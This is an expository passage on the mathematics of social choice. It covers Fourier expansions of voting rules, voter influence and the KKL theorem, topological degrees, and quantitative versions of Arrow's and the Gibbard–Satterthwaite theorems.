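We can write any rule between two alternatives as a polynomial in the votes. Take majority voting among three people. The product

(1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × (1 − x₃)/2

equals 1 if the votes are +1, +1 and −1, and 0 for any other list of votes. We can write a similar product for each of the eight possible lists, multiply it by the result for that list, and add them all up. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

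f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

If the votes are +1, +1 and −1, this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1. This polynomial is the rule's Fourier expansion. Every rule has exactly one, with a coefficient for each set of voters, though many may be zero. The first-level coefficients are those of single votes, such as x₁. We find the coefficient of any product of votes by multiplying the product by the rule's result and averaging over all possible lists of votes.

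The squares of the coefficients always sum to 1. The polynomial always equals +1 or −1, so its square always equals 1 and therefore averages to 1. When we expand the square, multiplying two different terms leaves a product of one or more votes, which averages to zero, so only the squares of the coefficients remain. For majority of three, the four nonzero coefficients each have a square of 1/4.

We can also find each voter's influence from the expansion. If we change voter i's vote, every term that contains xᵢ changes sign, and the other terms stay the same. Half the difference between the old and new results is therefore the sum of the terms containing xᵢ. This sum is +1 or −1 if voter i is pivotal and 0 otherwise, so the average of its square is voter i's influence. By the same argument as before, this average is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms containing xᵢ. For majority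 of three, the terms containing x₁ are ½x₁ and −½x₁x₂x₃, so voter 1's influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½.

For monotone rules, voter i's influence, Infᵢ, equals the first-level coefficient of xᵢ. This coefficient is the average of xᵢ times the result, which is the probability that voter i's vote matches the result minus the probability that it does not. The vote matches with probability (1 + Infᵢ)/2, so the difference is Infᵢ. This fails for parity with two or more voters, where every voter has an influence of 1 but all the first-level coefficients are zero.

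### The sum of squared influences

The squares of the first-level coefficients add up to the rule's first-level weight. For a monotone rule, this is

Inf₁² + Inf₂² + … + Infₙ²

The first-level weight cannot exceed 1, because the squares of all the coefficients sum to 1, and it equals 1 for a dictatorship. Conversely, suppose a monotone rule has a first-level weight of 1. All its other coefficients are then zero, so f(x) = Inf₁x₁ + … + Infₙxₙ. If everyone votes +1, f equals the sum of the influences. This sum must be 1, because f is always +1 or −1 and influences are never negative. The squares of the influences also sum to 1, which is possible only if one influence is 1 and the rest are zero, so the rule is a dictatorship.

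The sum of squared influences can be large even when all voters have equal influence. Under majority voting, each squared influence is about 2/(πn), so the n squares sum to about 2/π, or 0.64, however many voters there are. Economists use a similar sum to measure how concentrated a market is, but theirs is only 0.01 when 100 firms have equal shares. The two sums differ because market shares always sum to 1, while the sum of influences can grow with the electorate.

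The first-level weight is also lower if the majority vote has two stages. O'Donnell simplifies the US Electoral College to 51 equal states, where each state votes by majority and the majority of states wins. The weight is then about (2/π)², or 0.41. With the 710 tribes, it is 0.007.

The first-level weight measures how closely the result follows a weighted sum of the votes. It does not simply measure inequality, since all three rules give every voter the same influence. Majority voting follows the total number of votes on each side, so its first-level weight is high. Under the tribes rule, the result depends on whether the yes votes fall in the same tribe, so the total predicts the result poorly. The first-level weight is still useful for studying dictatorship, and the mathematician Gil Kalai used it to analyse how often rules produce cycles.

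### The smallest possible influence

Since the influences under a balanced rule sum to at least 1, at least one voter must have an influence of 1/n or more. Under Ben-Or and Linial's tribes rule, the largest influence is about ln n times this minimum. Ben-Or and Linial conjectured in 1985 that no balanced rule could improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Jeff Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that there is a constant c > 0 such that every balanced rule for n voters gives at least one voter an influence of at least c ln n / n. If a balanced rule gives all voters equal influence, the average number of pivotal voters must therefore grow at least as fast as ln n.

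This matters to anyone trying to buy votes. Under a monotone rule, fixing one voter's vote at yes changes the result only if the voter is pivotal and would have voted no, so the probability of a yes rises by half the voter's influence. We can then do the same with the most influential remaining voter, and so on. By the theorem, each step raises the probability by at least a certain amount until a yes is nearly certain. For any target probability below 100 percent, a coalition of about C · n / ln n voters can reach it, where C is a constant that depends on the target. As n grows, this becomes a smaller fraction of the electorate. By the same argument, a coalition of this size can make a no nearly certain.

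Under many rules, a far smaller coalition can sway the result. In a majority vote among a million people, a bloc of 2,000 who all vote yes wins about 98 percent of the time if everyone else votes at random. Under the tribes rule, the ten members of one tribe can guarantee a yes, but a coalition needs a member in each of the 710 tribes to guarantee a no. Miklós Ajtai and Linial constructed a rule under which a coalition needs on the order of n / (ln n)² members to have a noticeable effect in either direction.

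The argument about coalitions can fail when voters have more than two options. In 1992 Jean Bourgain and colleagues, including Kahn, Kalai and Linial, extended the theorem on influence to rules where each vote is a number between 0 and 1. They also said that applying the theorem repeatedly gave a result about small coalitions. In *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (2026), Friedgut reports that this result is false as stated and that the 1992 paper itself contains a counterexample.

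Influence is hard to measure because a voter may have much more power in one direction than in the other. Suppose 100 voters each independently give a proposal a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and the proposal fails if any score is below 0.01. It passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Each voter can decide the result whenever the other 99 scores are all at least 0.01, which also happens about 37 percent of the time. But a voter who promises to score at least 0.01 raises the chance of passing by only 0.4 percentage points, because they would probably have done so anyway. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take the same promise from 95 of the 100 voters.

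*A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) describes the same gap between a voter's influence and the effect of fixing their vote. Any one of the 100 voters can still make the proposal fail by giving it a score of zero. Friedgut proves that every monotone rule of this kind has a small coalition that can make at least one of the two results nearly certain, though it may not be able to choose which. The coalition needs at most a constant times n / (ε ln n) members to succeed with probability 1 − ε.

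### Three or more alternatives

With more than two alternatives, a voter can change their ranking in many ways, and only some of these changes may affect the winner. In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) therefore choose a profile at random, replace one voter's ranking with a different one chosen at random, and find the probability that the winner changes. Even a dictator changes the winner only by changing their first choice. With three alternatives, four of the five possible changes do this, so a dictator's probability is 4/5. They divide each voter's probability by the dictator's, so the index is always 1 for a dictator and 0 for a voter who can never change the winner. With two alternatives, it is the same as the Penrose–Banzhaf index.

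In one of their examples, three groups have 6, 5 and 3 votes, and each group's members all vote the same way. With two candidates, any two groups can outvote the third, so each has an index of 1/2. With three candidates, the index depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Group with 6 votes | Group with 5 votes | Group with 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places wins | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Runoff between the top two | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
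| Borda rule | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Most pairwise majority wins | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The Borda figures come from checking every possible change at all 216 profiles. Suppose the largest group ranks the candidates b > c > a, the middle group a > b > c, and the smallest c > b > a. The Borda scores are then 10 for a, 20 for b and 12 for c. The largest group can change the winner with four of its five other rankings and the middle group with three, but the smallest cannot change it.

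If the candidate with the most first places wins, and the groups vote honestly and have independent preferences, the largest group loses only when the other two groups have the same favourite. This becomes less likely as the number of candidates grows. The largest group's index rises from 0.67 with three candidates to 0.80 with five, and is 1 − 1/m with m candidates. The group therefore gets ever closer to being a dictator with only 43 percent of the votes.

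Kurz and colleagues also study the International Monetary Fund, whose 24-member Executive Board elects its Managing Director. Each member's share of the votes depends largely on the contributions of the countries they represent. A reform that took effect in 2016 raised China's share from 3.8 to 6.1 percent. If the board chooses among three candidates and the one with the most votes wins, the reform raises China's index from 0.12 to 0.20. The United States, with 16.5 percent of the votes, has an index of 0.70. A runoff would reduce the US index to 0.67 and give every other member more influence.

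These figures are estimates from simulations, because the board has more than four quintillion possible profiles. They leave out political alliances and the board's efforts to choose by consensus, so they show how much influence the voting system itself gives each member, rather than who is likely to get their way in a particular election.

### A whole number for each voter

Another way to assign numbers to voters comes from topology, which studies properties that survive continuous change. Suppose a group is deciding which way to move a monument, and each voter wants it moved as far as possible in some compass direction. A rule turns the voters' directions into one direction for the group. The rule is continuous if a small enough change in the voters' directions changes the group's direction only slightly.

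If voter i's direction turns once around the compass while everyone else's stays fixed, the group's direction must end where it started, so it makes a whole number of turns. Lauwers (1999), in *Topological Social Choice*, calls this number the voter's degree. It does not depend on the other voters' directions, because moving them gradually cannot make a whole number jump.

If all the voters make one full turn together, the number of turns the group makes is the sum of their degrees. If the group must choose any direction that everyone wants, this sum is 1. Two or more equal whole numbers cannot sum to 1, so a continuous rule with two or more voters cannot both respect such agreement and treat everyone alike. Respecting agreement does not by itself require one voter to have degree 1 and the others degree 0. For example, if the group's angle is twice voter 1's angle minus voter 2's, the degrees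 are 2 and −1.

The Pareto condition is stronger, because it also applies when voters want different directions but agree that one place is better than another. If everyone except voter i wants to go north, the condition requires the group's direction to lie on the shorter arc between north and voter i's direction. The group's direction therefore stays in the eastern half of the compass as voter i's direction approaches south from the east, and in the western half as it approaches from the west. By continuity, when voter i wants to go south, the group must go either north or south.

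If the group goes north, its direction never points south, whichever way voter i's direction points, so it cannot make a full turn and voter i's degree is 0. If the group goes south, its direction is never opposite to voter i's, so it must make one full turn when voter i's does, and voter i's degree is 1. Since the degrees sum to 1, exactly one voter has degree 1 and the rest have degree 0.

That voter can obtain any direction for the group by choosing the right vote, whatever the others do. But this vote may differ from the direction the voter wants, so the voter need not be a dictator. In one of Lauwers's examples, the group's direction is a weighted average of two voters' directions, and voter 1's weight increases with the angle between them. When the two directions are 30° apart, the group's direction is about 22° from voter 1's and 8° from voter 2's. At 60° it is halfway between them,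 and at 180° it is the same as voter 1's. Voter 1 has a degree of 1 and voter 2 has a degree of 0, yet voter 2 often affects the result, which is sometimes closer to voter 2's preferred direction than to voter 1's.

Chichilnisky (1982) proved in *The topological equivalence of the pareto condition and the existence of a dictator* that we can continuously deform any rule of this kind into a dictatorship if it meets one further condition. Lauwers cautions that the deformation may be "wild", so it is not obvious what this means for the original rule. The result also depends on allowing voters to prefer any compass direction. If every voter wants to go somewhere between north and east, an odd number of voters can choose the median direction. This rule is continuous, satisfies the Pareto condition and treats all voters alike.

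For rules that choose one winner from at least three alternatives, a similar whole number does identify a true dictator. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) assigns each voter such a number under any strategy-proof rule under which every alternative can win. The number is 1 if the voter is a dictator and 0 otherwise, and the proof shows that exactly one voter has a 1.

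## How rare cycles force a near-dictator: quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem

Suppose 100 voters rank three alternatives without ties, using a rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. Arrow's theorem guarantees a cycle at at least one of the 6¹⁰⁰ profiles. Under impartial culture, a single profile has probability 6⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Mossel points out that if cycles were that rare, one could argue that the theorem does not hold in practice. The group could share power widely without expecting to see a cycle.

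Research since 2002 has shown that if a rule satisfies independence and rarely produces a cycle, it either almost always follows (or reverses) one particular voter's ranking or almost always puts the same alternative first or last.

### Kalai's formula

Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, found a formula for the probability of a cycle in terms of a rule's Fourier expansion, which is the rule written as a polynomial in the votes. In the simplest case, the same function f decides all three pairs. Each voter says whether a is better than b, whether b is better than c, and whether c is better than a, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Let x, y and z be the lists of all the voters' answers to the three questions. The group's preferences form a cycle when f(x), f(y) and f(z) are all equal. In that case the expression

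¼ (1 + f(x)f(y) + f(y)f(z) + f(z)f(x))

equals 1. Otherwise, one of the products is +1 and the other two are −1, so the expression equals 0. Its average over all profiles is therefore the probability of a cycle. By symmetry, the three products have the same average, so

P(cycle) = ¼ + ¾ × the average of f(x)f(y)

This average depends on how a voter's first two answers are related. Of the six rankings, a above b above c gives two yeses, c above b above a gives two noes, and the other four give one of each. The product of the two answers therefore averages (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3.

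Now write f(x) and f(y) as polynomials and multiply them. Each term in a polynomial is the product of the votes of some set S of voters, times a coefficient f̂(S). If we multiply a term for one set by a term for a different set, some voter appears only once, and that voter's answer is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the result averages to zero. If the sets are the same, each voter in S contributes a factor of −1/3. This gives Kalai's formula, in which |S| is the number of voters in S:

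P(cycle) = ¼ + ¾ Σ (−1/3)^|S| f̂(S)²

The squared coefficients sum to 1, so we can treat them as weights. Level k consists of the terms with k votes, and every unit of weight at a level adds a fixed amount to the probability of a cycle:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability per unit of weight | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 7/27 | 20/81 |

Only the first level adds nothing. The next smallest amount is 2/9, at level 3, so if W is the first-level weight,

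P(cycle) ≥ (2/9)(1 − W)

For a monotone rule, W is the sum of the voters' squared influences, so the inequality relates how often cycles occur to how the rule distributes influence.

| Rule | W | Lower bound | Actual probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 3/4 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Parity of three | 0 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Majority, large electorate | 0.64 | 8.1% | 8.8% |
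| Two-stage majority, many large states | 0.41 | 13.2% | 14.6% |

We can check the figure for majority of three by counting. A cycle occurs when the three voters hold Condorcet's three rankings or the reverses of those rankings. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 1/18, produce a cycle.

The inequality implies Arrow's theorem for a single function f. If cycles never occur, the first-level weight W must be 1, and a rule with W = 1 is a dictatorship if it is monotone or satisfies unanimity. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis* carries out this proof in the proof checker Lean for functions that treat the two alternatives alike.

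The inequality also implies that cycles can't be rare when a monotone function gives all voters equal influence. No monotone rule has a larger total influence than majority voting, so each voter's influence is at most about √(2/(πn)), and W is at most about 2/π. In a large electorate, the probability of a cycle is therefore at least about (2/9)(1 − 2/π), or 8.1 percent. Keller (2018), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, attributes a bound of 0.0808 to Kalai, for neutral rules in which no voter has a special position. He also proves Kalai's conjecture that if the functions for the three pairs are monotone and balanced, cycles occur at most a quarter of the time, which is how often they would occur if the group tossed a coin for each pair.

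### From rare cycles to a near-dictator

If cycles are rare, W is close to 1. Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor proved that f must then be close to a dictatorship or a reversed dictatorship. As O'Donnell states the theorem, if W is at least 1 − δ and δ is small, f differs from one of these on a fraction of at most about δ/2 of the possible lists of votes. If the probability of a cycle is p, δ is at most 9p/2, so the fraction is at most about 9p/4. If one profile in 1,000 produces a cycle, there is a voter whose choice the group either follows about 99.8 percent of the time or reverses about 99.8 percent of the time.

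Two voters could not share the first-level weight. Suppose, for example, that the first-level part of f were (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The squares of its coefficients sum to 1, as required, but it only takes the values √2, 0 and −√2. The result of a vote is always +1 or −1, so this expression never approximates it well.

Mossel's proof extends this idea to any number of voters. Let L = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ be the first-level part of f. Since W is close to 1, the rest of f is small on average, so L is close to +1 or −1 for most lists of votes. Squaring L gives the sum of the aᵢ², which is W, plus a cross term 2aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ for each pair of voters. For most lists of votes, L² and W are both close to 1, so the cross terms must sum to nearly 0. A polynomial made of products of two votes can be this close to 0 so often only if its coefficients are small, so the sum of aᵢ²aⱼ² over all pairs is also small. But the aᵢ²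 sum to nearly 1, so one of them must be close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

The earlier rule for 21 voters, which follows voter 1 unless all 20 others disagree, differs from a dictatorship on about one list of votes in a million. Its first-level weight is about 1 − 2⁻¹⁸, so the inequality guarantees at least 0.85 cycles per million profiles. The actual number is about 0.95.

Kalai's theorem also allows a different function for each pair, as long as each function is balanced. It gives a constant C such that, if cycles have probability at most ε, all three functions are Cε-close to the same dictatorship, possibly a reversed one. The constant does not depend on the number of voters, so adding voters does not weaken the bound.

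### Why majority voting is hard to beat

Another way to look for a fair rule with few cycles is to require only that no voter has much influence. To see which such rule has the fewest cycles, suppose that f treats the two alternatives in each comparison alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the result. Each voter gives opposite answers to the first two questions with probability 2/3. If we reverse all the answers to the second question, the new list is therefore like a copy of the first list in which each vote is recorded wrongly with probability 1/3.

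Let D be the probability that these errors change the result. Kalai's formula then becomes

P(cycle) = (3D − 1)/2

The less often the faulty machine's errors change a rule's outcome, the fewer cycles the rule produces. A dictatorship does best, because only an error in the dictator's vote can change the outcome. It has D = 1/3 and no cycles. For majority voting in a large electorate, D is about 0.392, which gives the limiting cycle probability of 8.8 percent.

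Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved that no balanced rule in which every voter's influence is small withstands such errors appreciably better than majority voting, a result called the Majority Is Stablest theorem. It implies that for any margin, such as 0.1 percentage points, there is an influence threshold such that if every voter's influence is below it, the probability of a cycle is at least 8.8 percent minus the margin. This holds even if the three pairs have different functions, as long as all are balanced. A balanced rule with appreciably fewer cycles must therefore have a voter whose influence is above some fixed level, however large the electorate. For example, majority voting with three voters has a cycle probability of only 5.6 percent, and each voter has an influence of 1/2.

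One proof replaces the votes with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which hardly changes the relevant averages when no voter has much influence. The task is then to divide a space into two equally likely parts so that a random point and a slightly displaced copy of it fall in the same part as often as possible. Christer Borell had shown that a flat cut through the middle is best. Such a cut corresponds to adding up the votes, possibly with weights, and choosing the side with the larger total. In a large electorate without influential voters, no balanced rule can avoid cycles much better than majority voting does. Mossel remarks that this is a surprising reply to Condorcet, who saw cycles as a problem with majority voting.

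An influential voter may not make cycles rare. Suppose the group adopts the majority choice of voters 2 to n if voter 1 votes yes, and the opposite if voter 1 votes no. Voter 1 is always pivotal, but cannot make either result more likely without knowing how the others will vote. Under this rule, cycles occur about 30 percent of the time in a large electorate. Mossel's stronger version of the theorem covers such rules. If a balanced rule has appreciably fewer cycles than majority voting, some small set of voters must be able to noticeably change the odds of the result without knowing the other votes.

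These facts give a quick test to distinguish a dictatorship from a rule in which nobody has much influence. As O'Donnell describes it, we draw a random profile, apply f to each of the three pairs and check for a cycle. A dictatorship never produces a cycle, while a function with only small influences produces one at least about 8.8 percent of the time. With such a function, 50 random profiles will therefore include at least one cycle with a probability of about 99 percent.

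With more alternatives, majority voting is less likely to produce a ranking. Mossel shows that with k alternatives and a large electorate, this probability shrinks roughly like exp(−ck^(5/3)) for some constant c. The chance that one alternative beats all the others falls much more slowly, at a rate close to 1/k. Majority voting makes such a winner at least about as likely as does any other function that gives each voter only a small influence and treats the two alternatives being compared alike.

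### Rules that favour some alternatives

Kalai's theorem for three different functions requires them to be balanced, which excludes many rules. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* removes this requirement. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, which does not depend on the number of voters, such that any rule for three alternatives that satisfies independence and has a cycle probability below δ is ε-close to a rule that never produces a cycle. With k alternatives, the distance may be up to k² times as large.

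For three alternatives, the rules that never produce cycles either copy or reverse one voter's ranking, or always rank the same alternative first or last. With more alternatives, they are the block rules that Mossel had characterised. Cycles can therefore be rare without a near-dictator, because the rule may instead almost always rank the same alternative first or last.

Unanimity excludes the second explanation in Arrow's theorem, but it is too weak to do so when rare cycles are allowed. Suppose 100 voters have a default ranking of a above b above c, and the group reverses the order of a pair only if all the voters want it to. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence and treats all voters alike. A cycle requires every voter to prefer c to a, so its probability is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Cycles are this rare because the group ranking is almost always the default, whatever the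 voters prefer. Filmus explains that profiles on which everyone agrees are so rare in a large electorate that a rule can respect unanimity without being close to any cycle-free rule that respects it. For the same reason, unanimity does not exclude a rule that reverses voter 1's preferences except on pairs where all the voters agree.

The quantitative theorem therefore requires the stronger condition that, for every two alternatives a and b, the group ranks a above b with a probability that is not too small. Under this condition, any rule that is not close to a dictatorship or a reversed dictatorship produces a cycle with probability at least δ.

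### Two influential voters on different pairs

The proof shows that if voter 1's influence on a against b and voter 2's influence on b against c are both greater than ε, then the probability of a cycle is greater than ε³/36.

The first step is to show that both voters are often pivotal at the same profile. Voter 1 is pivotal on the first pair with probability above ε, and so is voter 2 on the second pair. These events are dependent because the same people's rankings determine both sets of answers, so one event might tend to occur when the other does not. Borell proved an inequality that limits this effect. When each voter's answers to the two questions have correlation −1/3, two events that each have probability at least ε occur together with probability at least ε³, compared with at least ε² if they were independent.

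In a profile where both voters are pivotal, with the rankings of voters 3 to n held fixed, voters 1 and 2 can choose rankings that settle the group's answer to the third question and make its answers to the other two match, as in the earlier two-voter proof of Arrow's theorem. At least one of the 36 combinations of their rankings therefore produces a cycle. So for a fraction of at least ε³ of the ways to fill in the other ballots, the chance of a cycle is at least 1/36, which makes the overall chance at least ε³/36.

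This proof shows that there are many bad profiles, not just the one found by the earlier proof. If both influences are above 0.1, more than 1 in 36,000 profiles produce a cycle, however many other voters there are.

### The other two cases

The bound is much weaker when each voter has little influence. Under majority voting with 101 voters, each voter has an influence of about 0.08, so the bound guarantees cycles at only about one profile in 70,000, although they actually occur at almost 9 percent of profiles. The guarantee approaches zero as the electorate grows, so a theorem that holds for any number of voters also needs another way to handle small influences.

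Mossel chooses a small threshold and calls on a different argument depending on which voters have influence above it:

- Two different voters are above the threshold on two different pairs. The argument above then applies.
- No voter is above the threshold on more than one pair. A strong form of the Majority Is Stablest theorem shows that replacing each function with a threshold rule, which says yes when the number of yes votes is high enough, cannot make cycles much more common. A direct calculation shows that the threshold rules have a noticeable probability of producing a cycle unless one alternative is nearly always first or last.
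- Only one voter is above the threshold on any pair. Mossel fixes this voter's ranking in each of the six possible ways and applies the previous argument to everyone else. If cycles are rare in all six cases, changing a few results turns the rule into one that never produces a cycle.

These cases cover every rule. If some voter is above the threshold on two pairs and another voter is above it on any pair, we can choose a different pair for each of them, which is the first case. If the voter above it on two pairs is the only voter above it on any pair, we have the third case. If no voter is above it on two pairs, we have the second case.

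A near-dictator can appear in the third case. Once voter 1's ranking is fixed, the other voters may have almost no effect on two of the pairs. If this happens for all six of voter 1's possible rankings, the group's preferences depend almost entirely on voter 1, unless one alternative is nearly always first or last regardless of voter 1's ranking.

### How few cycles are few enough?

Mossel's theorem gives δ = exp(−C/ε²¹), where C is a constant. For a rule at distance 0.1 from every cycle-free rule, the guaranteed cycle probability is exp(−C × 10²¹), which is too small to matter in practice unless C is extremely small. Mossel expected the true δ to be a power of ε.

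In *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Keller (2018) proved that, with three alternatives, a rule that satisfies independence and is at least ε away from every cycle-free rule has a cycle probability of at least Cε³, for some constant C. Halving the distance therefore divides this lower bound by eight.

Up to logarithmic factors, no better power is possible. In Keller's example, the group always ranks b above a. It also ranks b above c and c above a, unless an unusually large majority prefers the opposite. Each exception has probability ε. A cycle occurs only when both exceptions happen together, so that the group ranks b above a, a above c, and c above b. Voters who prefer c to b are less likely than others to prefer a to c, since only one of the six rankings includes both preferences. The probability of a cycle is therefore only about ε³, rather than the ε²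 it would be if the exceptions were independent. Removing the exception between b and c eliminates the cycles, so the rule is ε-close to one that always ranks b first.

The answer also depends on how we measure distance. Suppose we require that none of the three functions is ε-close to a constant or a dictatorship. For small ε, the guaranteed cycle probability is then close to a constant times ε^(9/8), which is much larger than ε³ but still not proportional to ε. For example, suppose the group nearly always ranks a last and decides between b and c by majority. In the rare cases where a large majority prefers a to b, a majority is less likely than usual to prefer b to c, so most of these exceptions cause no cycle. Kalai's proportional bound therefore does not hold without its assumption of balance.

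Keller's result settles the rate, but its constant is too small to give useful numbers because his proof uses Mossel's theorem when the distance is above 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰³. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* gives a more explicit bound for small electorates. If ε is below 1/324 and the cycle probability is below ε³/(36n³), the rule is 10ε-close to one that never produces a cycle. With 100 voters and ε = 0.003, a cycle probability below 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ puts the rule within 3 percent of a cycle-free one. That threshold is still tiny, but it is more than 10⁶² times the 6⁻¹⁰⁰ that Arrow's theorem provides.

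### When the votes are not uniform

Real voters do not choose among all the rankings with equal probability. Mossel reports that the result extends to any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability, as long as the voters choose independently from the same distribution. A rule that satisfies independence and rarely produces a cycle must again be close to one that satisfies independence and never produces a cycle, but δ now depends on the distribution as well as on ε.

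Keller's version of Kalai's formula, which covers distributions that give each ranking the same probability as its reverse, helps show how the chance of a cycle depends on the distribution. Suppose that each voter has a 45 percent chance of ranking a above b above c, a 45 percent chance of ranking c above b above a, and a 2.5 percent chance of holding each of the other four rankings. The electorate is sharply divided along a line with b in the middle. In a large electorate, majority voting then produces a cycle about 4.1 percent of the time, less than half the usual figure. As the two rankings that put b last become rarer, preferences come closer to being single-peaked, and cycles under majority voting disappear. The theorem requires every ranking to have a positive probability because of cases like this.

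By contrast, when voters are biased towards one ranking, majority voting can be a rule that almost never produces cycles. Suppose each voter ranks a above b above c with probability 25 percent and has each of the other five rankings with probability 15 percent. A voter then prefers a to b with probability 55 percent, and likewise b to c and a to c. With 10,001 voters, majority voting will almost certainly rank a above b above c.

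This is consistent with the theorem, because closeness is now measured on the profiles that are likely to occur. On those profiles, majority voting gives nearly the same result as a rule that ignores the voters and always ranks a above b above c. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that majority voting concentrates power in such an electorate. The theorem is most informative when the outcome is uncertain. It also assumes voters form their preferences independently, which is unlikely when they follow the same campaign.

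### When independence fails slightly

The rules so far satisfy independence exactly but sometimes fail to produce a ranking. Noam Nisan argued that it is more natural to consider rules that always produce a ranking but sometimes violate independence. Perhaps such a rule could share power by violating independence only very rarely.

Mossel gives a version of Nisan's argument against this. Suppose we choose a profile at random, then choose a second at random from those in which every voter has the same preference between a and b as in the first. Suppose also that, for each pair of alternatives a and b, a rule F ranks the pair differently in the two profiles with probability at most η. We can turn F into a rule G that satisfies independence exactly. G ranks a and b the way F most often ranks them across all the profiles in which every voter has their present preference between the two.

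If F ranks a above b at a fraction p of these profiles, it ranks them differently at two random ones with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the fraction where F and G differ. F and G therefore differ on any given pair with probability at most η, and with three alternatives they differ somewhere with probability at most 3η. Since F never produces a cycle, G produces one with probability at most 3η. If η is small enough, the quantitative theorem applies to G, so G must be close to a cycle-free rule that satisfies independence, and F must be close to the same rule.

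The Borda rule, for example, ranks a and b differently on the two random profiles about 15 percent of the time when there are three alternatives and a large electorate under impartial culture. For any set of preferences between a and b, the Borda rule most often favours the alternative that the majority prefers. G is therefore pairwise majority voting, which produces cycles 8.8 percent of the time. The Borda rule avoids these cycles by often violating independence. Nisan's argument shows that a rule can make these violations negligible only if it is close to a dictatorship or to another of the block rules.

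### Judgments and classifications

The same question arises for groups that answer linked yes-or-no questions, such as the three judges deciding a contract case. Alekseev and Filmus (2025) prove a general theorem in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*. Suppose a group decides each question using only the answers to that question. If its answers are consistent with high enough probability, its rule is close to one whose answers are always consistent. The required probability does not depend on the number of voters. The theorem applies to every finite set of linked yes-or-no questions, and to every distribution in which voters are independent and any consistent set of answers is possible. A ranking is a set of yes-or-no answers about pairs, so the quantitative Arrow theorem is a special case.

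In the contract case, the rules that are always consistent come in two kinds. In the first, the court says yes to a question only when every judge in a fixed set does. In the second, the court always says no to liability and to one of the other two questions, and can decide the remaining question in any way. A rule that is almost always consistent must be close to one of these. It need not have a near-dictator, because the fixed set can include several judges.

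Using the same function for every question can hide this structure. Suppose each voter answers yes or no to p, to q, and to whether at least one of them is false. If a group uses one function for all three questions and its answers are always consistent, that function is a dictatorship. Now consider a function that depends on how many voters say yes. If at most 60 percent do, the group says yes only when voters 1 and 2 both do. If more than 60 percent do, the group says yes when either of them does.

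If voters answer p and q at random, about half say yes to each, and about three quarters say yes to the third question. In a large electorate, the function therefore nearly always requires both voters for p and q, but only one of them for the third question. These decisions are consistent, yet the function is not close to a dictatorship. It is close to a rule that uses different functions for different questions. Alekseev and Filmus state their theorem in terms of such rules.

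This generality comes with a very poor bound. The inconsistency the proof requires may be as small as one divided by a tower of exponents (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), whose height grows as ε shrinks. Alekseev and Filmus obtain much better bounds for some sets of questions, but the general theorem can't be used to work out how consistent a real committee may safely be.

In May 2026 Filmus extended the approach to classification. Suppose several managers each assign five employees to three offices, leaving no office empty, and the firm combines their assignments one employee at a time. If the managers' assignments are independent and random, with every permitted assignment possible and no office favoured, the firm might hope to share power among the managers and only rarely leave an office empty.

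Filmus proves that if empty offices are rare enough and no employee nearly always goes to the same office, the firm's assignments almost always match those of one manager, possibly after a fixed relabelling of the offices. The condition on employees is necessary, because the firm could keep every office occupied by permanently assigning one employee to each, and let the managers vote on the other two employees. The theorem holds for any number of managers, provided there are at least two offices and at least as many employees as offices, except when there are exactly two of each.

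The earlier problem of deciding, pair by pair, which objects belong together leads to oligarchies instead. A grouping is inconsistent if, for example, it puts a with b and b with c but separates a from c. Filmus shows that a rule for at least three objects is close to one that puts two objects together exactly when every member of a fixed (possibly empty) set of voters does, provided that inconsistent groupings are rare enough and no pair is nearly always apart. Filmus assumes that voters choose at random and independently, that every consistent grouping is possible, and that the voters' choices favour no object.

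## How rare manipulation forces a near-dictator: quantitative versions of Gibbard–Satterthwaite

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves the same gap as Arrow's. It guarantees only one profile where a voter can gain from a false ballot, and the number of possible profiles may be enormous. If manipulation were that rare, voters could ignore it, and a group could share power widely while treating its rule as strategy-proof. Work since 2008 has closed most of this gap by showing that, under impartial culture, manipulation cannot be negligible under a rule that is far from every strategy-proof rule.

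### Manipulation power

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, measure how easily a voter can gain by lying. Voter i's manipulation power, Mᵢ, is the probability that replacing their ballot in a random profile with a random ballot produces a winner they rank above the original winner in their true ranking.

Suppose three voters choose among alternatives a, b and c by plurality rule, under which the alternative with the most first places wins and ties go to the alphabetically first. Voter 1 can gain only when all three voters have different favourites, so that a wins the tie. If voter 1's ranking is c, b, a, a vote for b elects b by two votes to one. If it is b, c, a, a vote for c elects c. These cases make up 2/27 of all profiles, and a third of random ballots have the first choice needed, so voter 1's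 manipulation power M₁ is 2/81, or about 2.5 percent. The other two voters have the same manipulation power, so the sum is 2/27.

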